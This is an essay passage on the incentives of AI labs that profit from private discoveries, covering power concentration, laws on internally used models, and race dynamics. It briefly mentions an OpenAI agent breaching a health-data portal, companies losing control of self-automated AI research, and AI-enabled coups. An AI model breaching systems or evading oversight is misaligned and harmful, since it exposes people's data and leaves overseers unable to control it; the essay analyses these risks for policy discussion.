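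Some discoveries are worth money to people who would misuse them. A lab that finds a software flaw, for example, can sell it to the company that needs to fix it or to somebody who wants to exploit it. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into iPhones, far more than most companies pay for a bug report. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find flaws in order to fix them, but a lab that depended on selling findings would face pressure to take the higher bid. It also could not withdraw a flaw after selling it, whereas Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable in June.

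### Power without customers

A private model also gives its owner an ability that nobody else has. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predict that the most advanced AI systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. They worry that a company could automate its own AI research and lose control of the result before anyone outside noticed, or that it could gain enormous economic and political power without the public or the government knowing.

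*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the second worry. A few leaders with exclusive use of a model better than everyone else at strategy, hacking and weapons design might be able to seize control of a country. The paper therefore treats wider access as a safeguard, since others could use similar systems to detect or resist the attempt.

Discovery revenue weakens an ordinary check on companies, the need to keep customers. If a lab earned as much from trading as Jane Street does, it could buy computing power and political influence without persuading any outsider that its model was safe. A lab that sells drugs is less independent because it has to satisfy regulators and drug companies, but they examine the molecule rather than the model.

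Wide access does not guarantee that power is widely spread either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI "deployed at scale" could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries. In June, US companies regained access to Mythos 5 while a European agency that had been using an earlier version was shut out. Discoveries can spread benefits more evenly, because anyone can read a patent and any manufacturer can copy a patented drug once the patent expires.

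Secrecy about a model is also a matter of degree. Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. Outsiders could learn a lot from the card, though they mostly had to trust the company's tests. They also rely on companies to disclose some incidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

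### What the law requires for internal use

Most AI laws focus on companies offering models to others, but the European Union's AI Act can also cover models used only internally. Its preamble excludes such models only if the processes they are used for are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A lab that sells molecules its model designed would arguably fail that test and have to follow the Act's rules. It might still be exempt, because the Act excludes models built and used solely for scientific research and development. A model trained only on chemistry has a better claim to this exemption than a general-purpose model like Claude.

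California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades their oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. But a developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. An independent lab waiting for its first royalties could stay below that threshold for a decade, however powerful its model. It would still have to report the most serious safety incidents and could not punish employees who raised safety concerns.

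The proposals before the US Congress differ in how much they would affect a lab that kept its model private. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which a lab that never released one might not need. The draft SAFE AI Act would matter far more to such a lab, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that it would accept evaluators inside the company whatever its rivals do, but would accept slower development only if the whole industry did the same.

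### Whether labs would race less

A lab with approved drugs could afford to stop training for a while, because its patents would keep earning money even if a rival had a much better model. A lab that sells access has no such protected income. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to customers disliking several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If a few months of weaker models have that effect, a year's pause would be extremely expensive.

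A lab gets this advantage only once it has made its discoveries. Until then, its incentives can be worse than if it sold access, because only one company can patent a given molecule. In the market for access, several labs make billions at once, and customers often use more than one model.

That rewards the strongest model less when the search depends more on luck. Suppose two labs are looking for the same molecule, and each has a constant chance of finding it each day. If one needs ten months on average and the other eleven, the faster lab wins about 52% of the time, so it is hardly worth rushing to get a slightly better model. If each lab's search instead takes almost exactly its average time, the faster lab nearly always wins. Trading rewards a lead even more steeply, since in the earlier example a model with twice the advantage earned eight times the profit.

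Labs can avoid some of these contests by choosing different fields, as Anthropic has done with rare muscle diseases, but the most valuable targets will attract every lab.

Secrecy could make a race between labs more or less dangerous. A lab that can't see its rivals' models may assume the worst and hurry, much as the US did in the late 1950s when it greatly overestimated the number of Soviet missiles. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, knowing more about one another's progress increases the danger, because teams that can see they are nearly level cut precautions to get ahead. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which is more realistic for superintelligence than for a drug such as a psoriasis pill.

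The two races overlap, however, because a private model can also do AI research. According to prospectus passages that Nolan quotes, Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to build its own successors. In June, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI able to do this without people directing each step "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic would support a pause only if several other leading labs paused too.

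A lab that earned its revenue from discoveries would have the same incentive. A better training method is a discovery it could use immediately, without a patent, a clinical trial or a buyer, and it would make every later search more productive. Unless the lab had committed not to, it would probably use its private model to look for better training methods first.
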